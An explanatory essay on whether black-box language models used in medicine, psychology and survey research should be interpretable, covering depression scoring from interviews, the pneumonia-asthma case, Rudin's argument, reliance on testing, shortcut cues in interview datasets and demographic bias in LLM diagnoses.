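# Transparency of black-box language models in medicine and psychology, and the limits of interpretable text analysis

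## What is a black-box language model, and which decisions about people depend on one?

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on large amounts of text until it can represent or generate language. It is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from its input to its output. Hospitals, psychologists and survey researchers now apply such models to texts by and about people, such as clinical notes, interviews, chats and free-text survey answers. The models produce summaries, advice, labels or numbers that somebody may act on. Many researchers and clinicians want to be able to inspect how the text led to the action, but whether inspection improves the action is a separate question.

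### The basic terms

Software cannot calculate with words directly, so text analysis begins by turning them into numbers. The simplest way is to count how often words such as "tired" or "friend" appear. A language model instead computes an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "happy", whose embedding is closer to that of "joyful" than to that of "depressed". Unlike a word count, a single number in an embedding usually means nothing on its own.

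A classifier is a calculation that sorts a text into a category, such as "depressed" or "not depressed". A large language model (LLM) has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Its user can ask for the category in a written instruction, called a prompt, instead of using a separate classifier.

A model can be a black box because of its size or because its owner keeps it secret. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs an LLM called Qwen3-235B on its own server. The hospital has all 235 billion of the model's parameters, but reading them at one per second would take more than 7,000 years and would not explain why the model left a test result out of a summary. OpenAI has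 not published the parameters of its model GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot read them at all. Even a scoring formula with five terms is a black box to a patient if the company that owns it will not show it. Publishing a large model's parameters ends the secrecy but leaves the model too large to understand, so "open" models can also be black boxes.

A system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect its data, design, testing and individual outputs. A clinic that publishes its screening tool's error rates is transparent about testing, even if nobody can follow the tool's calculation. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow, such as a score that adds a point for every word about sadness and subtracts one for every word about friends. Feuerriegel and colleagues rank word lists as the most interpretable method and LLMs as the least, with the order reversed for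 accuracy.

The usual substitute for inspecting a black box directly is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate step produces after the model has given its output. For example, software might highlight "hopeless" in an interview as a word that supposedly raised a depression score. The explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the score, so it fails if the model responded to the length of the interview and would have given the same score without that word. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, and "hopeless" will probably convince a clinician whether or not the word affected the score.

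### From an interview to a referral

Every tool represents a text as numbers and uses them to assign the text a number or label, called a text score, which then informs a decision. Screening for depression is a convenient example.

The eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) is a screening tool that asks how often in the last two weeks a person has had each of eight problems: little interest or pleasure, low mood, disturbed sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and slowed or agitated movement. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 24. *Income inequalities, social support and depressive symptoms among older adults in Europe* gives the usual bands: below 5 no significant symptoms, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. The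 PHQ-8 omits the question on suicidal thoughts that the longer PHQ-9 includes. PHQ-8 labels are people's own reports, not clinical diagnoses, according to *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026).

Researchers have long tried to estimate this score from interviews. DAIC-WOZ, a standard research collection, contains interviews with 189 people whose PHQ-8 scores are on file. The interviewer is an animated character named Ellie, controlled by a human operator. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) presents a system for detecting depression in such interviews. As is typical, the system's last step is to predict the eight item scores, add them up and count a total of 10 or more as a positive screen.

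In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 880 LLM set-ups score 189 interviews. The set-ups combined 11 open models with different prompt wordings, portions of the conversation and ways of turning the answer into a score. One participant scored 5 on their own questionnaire, which is mild and well under the threshold of 10, but half of the set-ups gave the same person 10 or more. This was research, and no referral depended on the scores. But if a clinic offered an assessment to everyone who scored 10 or more, its choice of set-up would determine whether this person was offered one.

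An inspector could have examined something at every link. The text is the easiest to check, for whether the transcript is accurate and whose words went into the model. When Lin replaced manual transcripts with automatic ones, a median of 5% of screening decisions changed, with a maximum of 37%. The representation is the opaque link, because an inspector can read a table of word counts but not the row of decimals that makes up an embedding.

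The text score gives an inspector more to check, at least if the tool reports all eight items, because the inspector can compare the score for sleep with what the person said about sleep. The inspector can also read the prompt, but that may not show how its wording affects the results. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. Both versions look sensible, and only testing reveals the difference. Testing also measures the typical error. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest text-only models miss the PHQ-8 total in these interviews by 3.55 to 3.85 points on average, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the mild band over the threshold.

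The decision rule, to refer anyone who scores 10 or more, is the easiest part of the process to understand, but the cut-off is still a choice. A validation study in Spanish primary care, *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression*, found that a cut-off of 7 gave the best balance between detecting depression and not flagging people without it. Cut-offs differ even within the interview research. *HiMA-MDD* counts a score of exactly 10 as positive, whereas *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* gives its cut-off as above 10.

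### Where such models are at work

In medicine the models mostly advise or summarise, and a clinician decides. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an advisory tool at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. Its users were clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who often have no senior colleague to consult. The software sent what the officer typed into the record, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o and displayed the resulting advice with a green, yellow or red signal, which is the text score here. A person can read the prompt that set the severity thresholds for each colour, but not how GPT-4o applied them to a given patient. The officers were free to ignore the advice. In 1,000 red-alert cases that experts reviewed, they followed it fully in 195, partly in 573 and not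 at all in 232. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for about 2% both with and without the tool, with no significant difference, although the officers who had the tool wrote better notes.

The Brussels hospital's assistant has the more limited task of finding information in the patient record. Griot and colleagues report that 1,028 physicians, nurses and students held 14,910 conversations with it between May and October 2025. In the pilot before the rollout, summarising and looking things up made up nearly three-fifths of the uses, and requests for possible diagnoses another quarter. Each answer lists the documents consulted, which makes its sources transparent and lets a physician check statements against them. The list is less helpful for noticing what an answer leaves out, and omission was the most common reason pilot users gave for a bad rating (6 of the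 16 with a stated reason).

Commercial products now do the same job. In September, OpenAI announced in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT for Healthcare can draw on patient records in Epic and point to supporting entries in the chart. The Brussels hospital also uses Epic as its record system. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is read-only, and clinicians remain responsible for checking the record and for decisions about care.

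In psychological assessment, the model is closer to the judgement itself, because its output is a measurement of the person. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 859 papers on AI in psychology in 2000 and 29,979 in 2025. In a recent case, Tieleman and colleagues at the company Slingshot AI estimated PHQ-9 scores from people's first week of chats with Ash, an AI mental health tool. They adapted an open LLM with 27 billion parameters to output a single number and no text. On 422 users kept out of training, the estimate differed from the questionnaire score by 3.98 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 27. The sample consisted mostly of people with marked symptoms, and the model tended to overestimate low scores. Of 29 users with minimal symptoms, 10 received an estimate of 10 or more. The company aims to monitor users without a questionnaire,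 making a new estimate whenever they write. People who fill in the PHQ-9 know which answers made up their score, but people who receive this kind of estimate have no comparable information.

In social science, the typical task is coding, which means sorting free-text answers into categories. Soria's *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding* describes LLM classification of texts as becoming routine in the field. Pew Research Center, the American pollster, built a benchmark of 1,200 human-coded survey answers. Agreement on the double-coded answers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pew's researchers then wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, compared its labels with the human ones, and corrected the prompt where the errors had a pattern, repeating the process until they were satisfied with the agreement. Pew also commits to describing any meaningful use of AI for such coding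 in a report's methodology section. These practices make the use and testing of GPT-4o public, but they don't reveal how the model computes its labels.

A decision about a person is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously harm that person's health, freedom or livelihood and is hard to notice or undo in time, so the stakes depend on how a model's output is used. An error in a PHQ-8 estimate does little direct harm to the respondent if the estimate only feeds into a published average, but it can deprive someone of treatment if the estimate determines who gets an appointment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated LLM advice at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In 118 encounters, however,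 the amended notes fully removed a risk that the clinician's first version had contained.

### The claim that transparency makes decisions principled

The argument for making black-box language models more transparent is often ethical. *SENTECON* (Victoria Lin and Morency, 2023) presents a method that uses a language model to score sentences on named, readable categories. Its ethics statement lists three worries about black-box models: they are opaque, they tend to reproduce and even amplify the social biases in their training data, and they pick up spurious links between irrelevant parts of a text and the outcome. Because healthcare, psychology and social science increasingly use these models, Lin and Morency call it crucial to make them more transparent so that people make decisions "in a principled way".

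That sentence contains two claims. The first is that inspection is needed, because without it nobody can tell whether a decision rests on proper grounds. The second, implied by the word "ensure", is that principled decisions will follow once people can see how the model works. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because an inspector may see that a referral rule gives weight to something it should not, and the clinic may still keep the rule. The first claim is also open to dispute, since thorough testing of results might keep decisions sound even if nobody can read the model.

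Lin and Morency give reasons to doubt the guarantee. They hope that users of their method will evaluate models for bias and enforce correct relationships between inputs and outputs. Transparency makes this possible, but users still have to do it. They also acknowledge that the language model underneath their readable categories may have its own biases, so a user's conclusions about a category and an outcome "may also contain elements of bias".

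## Why look inside a model that already predicts well?

People want to look inside a model that already predicts well for several reasons. A hospital may want to find the model's errors before they harm anyone. A patient may want reasons for a decision, or a chance to dispute it. Someone has to be accountable for mistakes, and a scientist may hope to learn from the model why people fall ill or act as they do. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) treats explainability as inseparable from trust, accountability and transparency. But a company can accept liability for errors even if no one can follow its model's calculation, so each aim needs its own argument for inspecting the model.

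### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The best-known case of inspection catching an error comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The researchers compared methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Neural networks did best, reaching 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of patient characteristics into a probability. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

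They were worried because another, less accurate method had produced readable if-then rules, one of which stated that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the project's goal was a model to help decide who gets a hospital bed. A model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would lead hospitals to send them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

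The neural networks had almost certainly picked up the same pattern, since they learned from the same kind of data. The researchers could have fixed that, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma variable, but they gave up on the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might count pregnancy as protective and recommend against admission. The logistic regression contained the asthma pattern too, but as one visible weight that anybody could set to zero or make positive.

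Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They fitted an additive model, which uses a separate curve to convert each characteristic into points and then adds up the points. Ten more terms cover pairs of characteristics, such as age and cancer, bringing the total to 56 terms, each of which fits on a graph. If the points add up to s, the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An average patient, with a risk of about 10%, has a total of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and one extra point raises this patient's risk to about 23%.

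The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had noticed neither of these two patterns. The rule-based system had exposed the asthma problem, but it had not learned a rule about chest pain, according to the abstract of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

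Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed this. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that counts asthma as protective predicts their deaths better than a corrected model. The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous error that accuracy tests miss.

The asthma example is weaker evidence that reading a model is enough, because somebody had to know enough medicine to find the rule absurd, and most patterns are less obvious. The additive model also shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the earlier jump reflects retirement and changes in health insurance, and whether the later one reflects how doctors treat the very old or is an artefact of the model. The graphs don't show which explanations are right. Somebody could also have foreseen the asthma problem without opening any model,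 by asking what the data recorded. The data recorded deaths among patients who had received the usual treatment, and the low-risk prediction was correct for those patients, but the project needed to know who would die without a hospital bed.

### Rudin's argument for starting with interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against trying to get both accuracy and transparency by adding a post-hoc explanation to an accurate black box. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. If the imitation were perfect, a hospital could use the readable model and discard the black box. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor who cannot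 tell which patients those are has little reason to rely on it for anyone.

Two models can reach the same answer from different information, so matching a model's outputs is not enough to show what information it uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal record in the available data, so a formula that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of a model that does not. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations.

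An interpretable model avoids both difficulties because its calculation is the explanation. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes uses to start from interpretable models, and suggests two possible rules. The stricter rule would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

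Rudin's summary, "Explanations must be wrong", is stronger than the argument supports. A summary can leave things out without stating anything false. Some explanations also don't try to imitate the whole model. A bank can tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have led to approval, and confirm this exactly by rerunning the model. The argument about imitation doesn't apply to such statements. Rudin objects to them for separate reasons: the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and they don't help anyone take account of facts outside the database. Researchers have to test how faithful any particular method is.

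The stricter rule would not make predictions for patients less accurate, since it applies only where an interpretable model does as well. Rudin expects that to be common, and calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or the number of previous strokes, and it assumes that analysts can clean the data and redefine variables after studying their first results. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors.

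There is also a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models often come close to the best achievable accuracy on a finite dataset, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Accurate interpretable models are therefore likely to exist in many fields. This argument does not prove that one exists for a given problem, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

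The pneumonia results support Rudin up to a point. On the 14,199 patients, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. But on this dataset the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. The researchers of the 1990s did give up accuracy for readability. Caruana and colleagues give no result for the additive model on the dataset with the gap of 0.86 to 0.77, so it's unclear whether it would have closed that gap.

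Text does not meet Rudin's main condition, which is structured data with meaningful features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) class text with images and sound as raw data, in which a single word or pixel is not useful on its own, and accept that neural networks currently have an advantage there. They recommend neural networks with interpretable parts, and report that these match black boxes even on difficult image benchmarks. The eight answers on a PHQ-8 form are structured data, but a language model estimates them from an interview, which is not. To build an interpretable model of the interview, researchers first have to turn the words into meaningful features and measure how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

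### The case for relying on tests

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works remains uncertain. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) report that the philosopher Alex John London uses both examples to argue that if medicine accepts drugs because they work in practice, it can accept models on the same grounds. London expects patients to care more that something works than that their doctor knows why. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret puts patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that make up for the risk.

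Hatherley and colleagues reply that accurate output alone does not improve patients' health. Outcomes also depend on how clinicians interpret the output and whether they act on it, so a less accurate model that clinicians understand may do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. In the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o, for example, better notes did not lead to significantly fewer treatment failures. But that trial did not compare a readable tool with an unreadable one, so it can't show that readability would have helped. A trial that measures patients' health also already takes clinicians' reactions into account. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to relying on accuracy scores than to relying on tests in general.

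The comparison with drugs has limits. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. People also choose how an algorithm works and could have chosen otherwise, while aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature.

Critics of black boxes may also be applying a double standard. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. A psychiatrist who says that a patient's flat voice prompted a referral may be mistaken about the reason, yet clinics accept such judgements every day. On this view, clinics have no grounds for rejecting software that is equally opaque and at least as reliable. Hatherley and colleagues find this a powerful argument against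 banning opaque systems altogether, but clinics can still prefer an interpretable system for its advantages. A points-based score can show its actual calculation, which no psychiatrist can do, so it is reasonable to ask for the calculation when it is available.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, question whether transparency can provide grounds for trust. If one program sorts skin lesions into cancerous and harmless, and a second shows which shapes and colours supposedly decided the result, a doctor needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. It may leave out relevant variables or group cases misleadingly, and a third program used to check it would itself need checking. Durán and Jongsma propose to rest trust instead on what they call computational reliabilism, under which people are justified in believing an algorithm's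 output if evidence from outside the algorithm, such as thorough testing and a record of successful use, shows that it reliably gives correct results. They add that a doctor must have reliable knowledge that a patient has cancer before acting, but that this knowledge does not settle which treatment is right.

The regress is a serious problem for explanations from a second program, and Durán and Jongsma largely agree with Rudin about those. It is a much weaker objection to a score with five terms, because the reader can add them up without a second program. The argument is not a reason to choose a black box over an equally good interpretable model.

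A reliable model can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly learns to predict serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model's predictions stay the same, so it recommends too much treatment. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused trouble, and nobody notices, because once a tumour is removed, no one can see whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. Their example supports repeated testing more than it supports looking inside the model, although a readable weight on the postcode would have allowed someone to question it as soon as the factory closed.

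Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a doctor has to decide about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation, both on data like those used in development and on data from elsewhere. Rudin could accept their criticism of post-hoc explanations and still reject this remedy, because validation can miss errors like the asthma rule. Data from other hospitals that also sent asthma patients to intensive care would have confirmed the rule. A trial in which the model decided who was admitted could have exposed the error, but only by sending some of those patients home.

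Mesinovic and colleagues want both validation and explanation, with more explanation for riskier uses. They would accept basic traceability for discharge summaries, ask for step-by-step reasons checked against guidelines when an LLM advises a clinician, and require full transparency before an LLM sorts patients by urgency on its own. They concede that the reasons an LLM writes out are often not factually grounded, so nobody yet knows how to achieve the full transparency they require of a large model in the riskiest uses.

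### Predicting what people do and explaining why

So far the aim has been a good decision about a patient, and a correct prediction helps with that however it was produced. Psychologists and social scientists often want to know why people act as they do, and a correct prediction may be of little use for that. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three things an LLM might do with a human decision: predict the choice, give a plausible rationale for it, or explain it. Explaining it requires evidence that the account tracks what actually generated or shaped the decision.

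Suppose people turn down a gamble and an LLM predicts this correctly. They may dislike risk in general, they may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or the possible loss may have caught their attention. All of these can fit the same choices, so an accurate prediction doesn't distinguish between them. If the LLM also generates the explanation that people were afraid of losing, it may sound right because such sentences are common in psychology books. People's own explanations can be unreliable too. Wang cites experiments in which researchers secretly manipulated the outcome of people's choices and the participants still gave convincing reasons for them.

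Researchers have also trained LLMs to write out reasoning that helps to predict people's risky choices. Wang regards this as the strongest evidence so far, because the text contributes to a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. But the LLM may not have used the reasoning it wrote, and even if it did, the person may have reached the choice in a different way.

The second gap affects interpretable models just as much. A formula with three terms might predict who will drop out of therapy, and anyone could read how it reaches its answer, but that would not show that those three things make people leave. Caruana and colleagues make the same point about their own graphs, which are based on correlation and would change if they added or removed variables. Inspecting a model can suggest a hypothesis. The asthma rule pointed to a real fact, that intensive care was saving asthma patients, but people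 needed knowledge of hospitals to infer this from the rule.

Under Wang's proposed standard, a researcher first states what the account is supposed to explain, such as sensitivity to losses. The researcher then names weaker explanations that would produce the same evidence, for instance that the model predicts the choice and then writes a reason to match. The test must also suit the claim. For sensitivity to losses, the researcher could describe the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses and see whether choices shift as the account implies. For a claim about attention, tracking people's gaze or hiding some of the information would be a better test. A successful result applies only to the kinds of task and people tested. Wang still values LLMs as predictors and as sources of hypotheses, and in some research prediction is enough. Pew's coding of survey answers, for example, aims to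 reproduce the labels that trained people would give.

### Which aims require an interpretable model?

A patient who asks why a clinic recommends chemotherapy mostly wants to know whether it is a good idea. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how somebody reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows that the judgement is good. A doctor can justify the treatment by citing trial results and the patient's wishes, without tracing the software's calculation. The black box becomes an obstacle when it contains a value judgement. Véliz and colleagues describe a model whose recommendation may depend on assumptions, which neither doctor nor patient can see or question, about how much pain a longer life is worth. An interpretable model would expose such assumptions. But a clinic could instead use a black box only to predict survival and side effects, and let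 the patient weigh them. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

The information a person needs to contest a decision depends on their complaint. Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS forms have affected bail decisions. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. To correct an error, defendants need to see their entries and have the score recalculated, which is possible with any model. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Judges could learn this from a published list of inputs. But someone who objects that a factor counts too heavily needs to know its actual weight, which requires an interpretable model or at least an explanation whose faithfulness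 has been checked.

Responsibility is mostly a matter for law and contracts. Rudin complains that companies profit from black boxes without necessarily being responsible for individual predictions, and *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes the division of professional and legal responsibility for AI-supported diagnoses as unresolved. A legislature could already make the vendor of a black box liable, and a court would then need records of the model version, the input and the output. The clinician's responsibility is harder to settle, because it seems unfair to blame someone for following advice they could not check. Véliz and colleagues suggest, as an open question, that transparency might protect against excessive trust in software by making it easier to hold clinicians accountable for their decisions.

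Whether people need to look inside a model to find its errors depends on what they can check by other means. Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretability when the stakes are low or when a person can verify the result afterwards, as with software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. A physician can likewise compare a statement in a summary with the patient's record. Nobody can check a depression score estimated from a week of chats this directly, so the clinic depends on tests against questionnaires or clinical interviews. Thorough tests may be enough for monitoring, but not when the score will change who gets treated and the training data come from people treated under the old rules. In that situation, which the pneumonia researchers faced, past records can't show what the new rule will do, and a trial exposes patients to the error. There is then a strong case for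 an interpretable model, even a somewhat less accurate one, provided that someone with the relevant medical knowledge reads it before the clinic uses it.

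## What errors can a good accuracy score hide?

An accuracy score counts how often a model's answers match the labels in a test set, whatever the reason for the match. A model can score well by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a valid basis for the answer. If the training and test data come from the same source, the shortcut works in both and the score stays high. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was likewise present in both, so ordinary tests did not expose it. Text offers far more possible cues than a table of patient characteristics, and some would not occur to a clinician.

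### Detecting depression without the patient's words

Many systems for detecting depression learn from the DAIC-WOZ interviews, which the animated character Ellie conducts. Some researchers give their models only the participant's words, but systems that also get Ellie's questions as context have tended to score higher. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected in *DAIC-WOZ* that the questions revealed who was depressed.

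The researchers trained two kinds of model, each in one version that received only the participants' words and another that received only Ellie's. They trained the models on 107 interviews and evaluated them on 35, of which 12 were with depressed people. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model flags most of the depressed people and few of the others. They averaged this with the equivalent figure for the control group, and a perfect score is 1. Longformer, a language model for long documents, scored 0.72 on the participants' words and 0.84 on Ellie's. The second model, which represents words and interviews as a network of linked points, scored 0.85 and 0.88.

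These scores mean that Longformer got nine interviews wrong using the participants' words and five using Ellie's, while the network model got five and four wrong. A difference of one interview proves little. Strikingly, though, the models given only Ellie's words did at least as well as those given the participants' words.

This is possible because Ellie's follow-up questions depend on the participant's answers. Ellie's operator chooses among 191 set phrases. Ellie may ask any participant, "have you been diagnosed with depression". If the participant says yes, Ellie asks how long ago that was, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A transcript of Ellie's side alone therefore reveals the participant's answer.

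The network model gives each word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so Burdisso and colleagues could see which words it used and where they fell in the interview. In Ellie's lines, these words clustered in one stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. In one interview, the model relied entirely on four questions from this stretch, which did not include the question about a diagnosis that Ellie can ask anyone. When the researchers retrained Longformer on the second half of Ellie's lines, it scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview, compared with 0.60 for the first half. They then deliberately exploited the shortcut by flagging only people whom both versions of the network model had flagged, and reached 0.90, the best result to date from text alone.

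A past diagnosis has some bearing on whether a person is depressed now, but the PHQ-8 covers the last two weeks, and the participant in that interview was diagnosed at about the age of ten. The interviewer also already knows the answer, so a tool that repeats it adds nothing. The experiment shows that Ellie's questions are enough to predict the label, so models trained on both sides of the conversation probably use them, but it does not prove that any particular model does. Proving this would require deleting the follow-up questions from finished transcripts and checking whether that model's output changes.

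Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on two more collections. E-DAIC uses the same interview format with a fully automatic Ellie. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. Its interviewers were told to say as little as possible, yet Longformer reached 0.98 on their words and 0.79 on the participants'. The questions that distinguished the two groups were about family, work and the past week, and it is unclear why. On E-DAIC the differences were small. The network model did slightly better with the interviewer's words, and Longformer did slightly worse.

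These figures, like the 0.90 from 2024, come from development data, which researchers use to choose among versions of a model. Results on the separate DAIC-WOZ test set were more mixed. Longformer did better with the participants' words (0.68, against 0.53 with Ellie's), while the network model did slightly better with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). Both of the network model's scores were 0.26 lower than on the development set. The researchers had tried several set-ups and kept the one that did best on the development interviews, which inflates the score on those interviews. A score of 0.88 can therefore be misleading because of both the shortcut and the selection.

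Watawana and colleagues suggest isolating the participant's turns. This removes Ellie's questions, but traces of them remain in the answers. For example, a participant who explains why they gave up therapy as a teenager has evidently been asked about it.

### Exam questions without the expected answer

Exam results are the usual evidence that a general-purpose LLM knows medicine. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. A model could do well on such questions by working through the case or by recognising which option usually goes with which description.

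Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice collection, and replaced the correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the replacement was the correct choice in 68 of the altered questions. The researchers gave six models both versions of these 68 questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

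Every model did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. That is too strict, because the original version lets a model pick the best option, while the new one requires it to be confident enough to reject all the others. Doctors might find that harder too, but the study did not test any. The result does show that the original scores depended partly on having the right answer listed, and doctors don't get a list of options when they see patients. The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, so later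 models may well lose even less, but nobody seems to have published a rerun on them.

### The same symptoms in a different patient

An ordinary accuracy test presents each case once, so it cannot show whether the answer would have changed for a patient of a different race or income. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how Mahmud Omar and co-workers tested for such changes by giving nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds and identical clinical details. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

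GPT-5 did no better in a retest. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) used 500 emergency cases and the same 32 labels. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case. GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

The clearest example of a good score hiding such differences comes from psychiatry. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short case descriptions, each beginning with a sentence or two about the patient's gender, race, age, income, English and place of residence. Half then described unmistakable anorexia. The other half were ambiguous, with weight loss and reduced appetite but also low mood and social withdrawal. They asked ten models from five developers for the single most likely diagnosis.

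The models diagnosed anorexia in almost 100% of the clear cases, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients, although the clinical text was identical. Black patients therefore received this diagnosis 2.5 times as often as White patients. McCalla and colleagues describe them as over six times more likely to receive it, but that figure is an odds ratio. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients.

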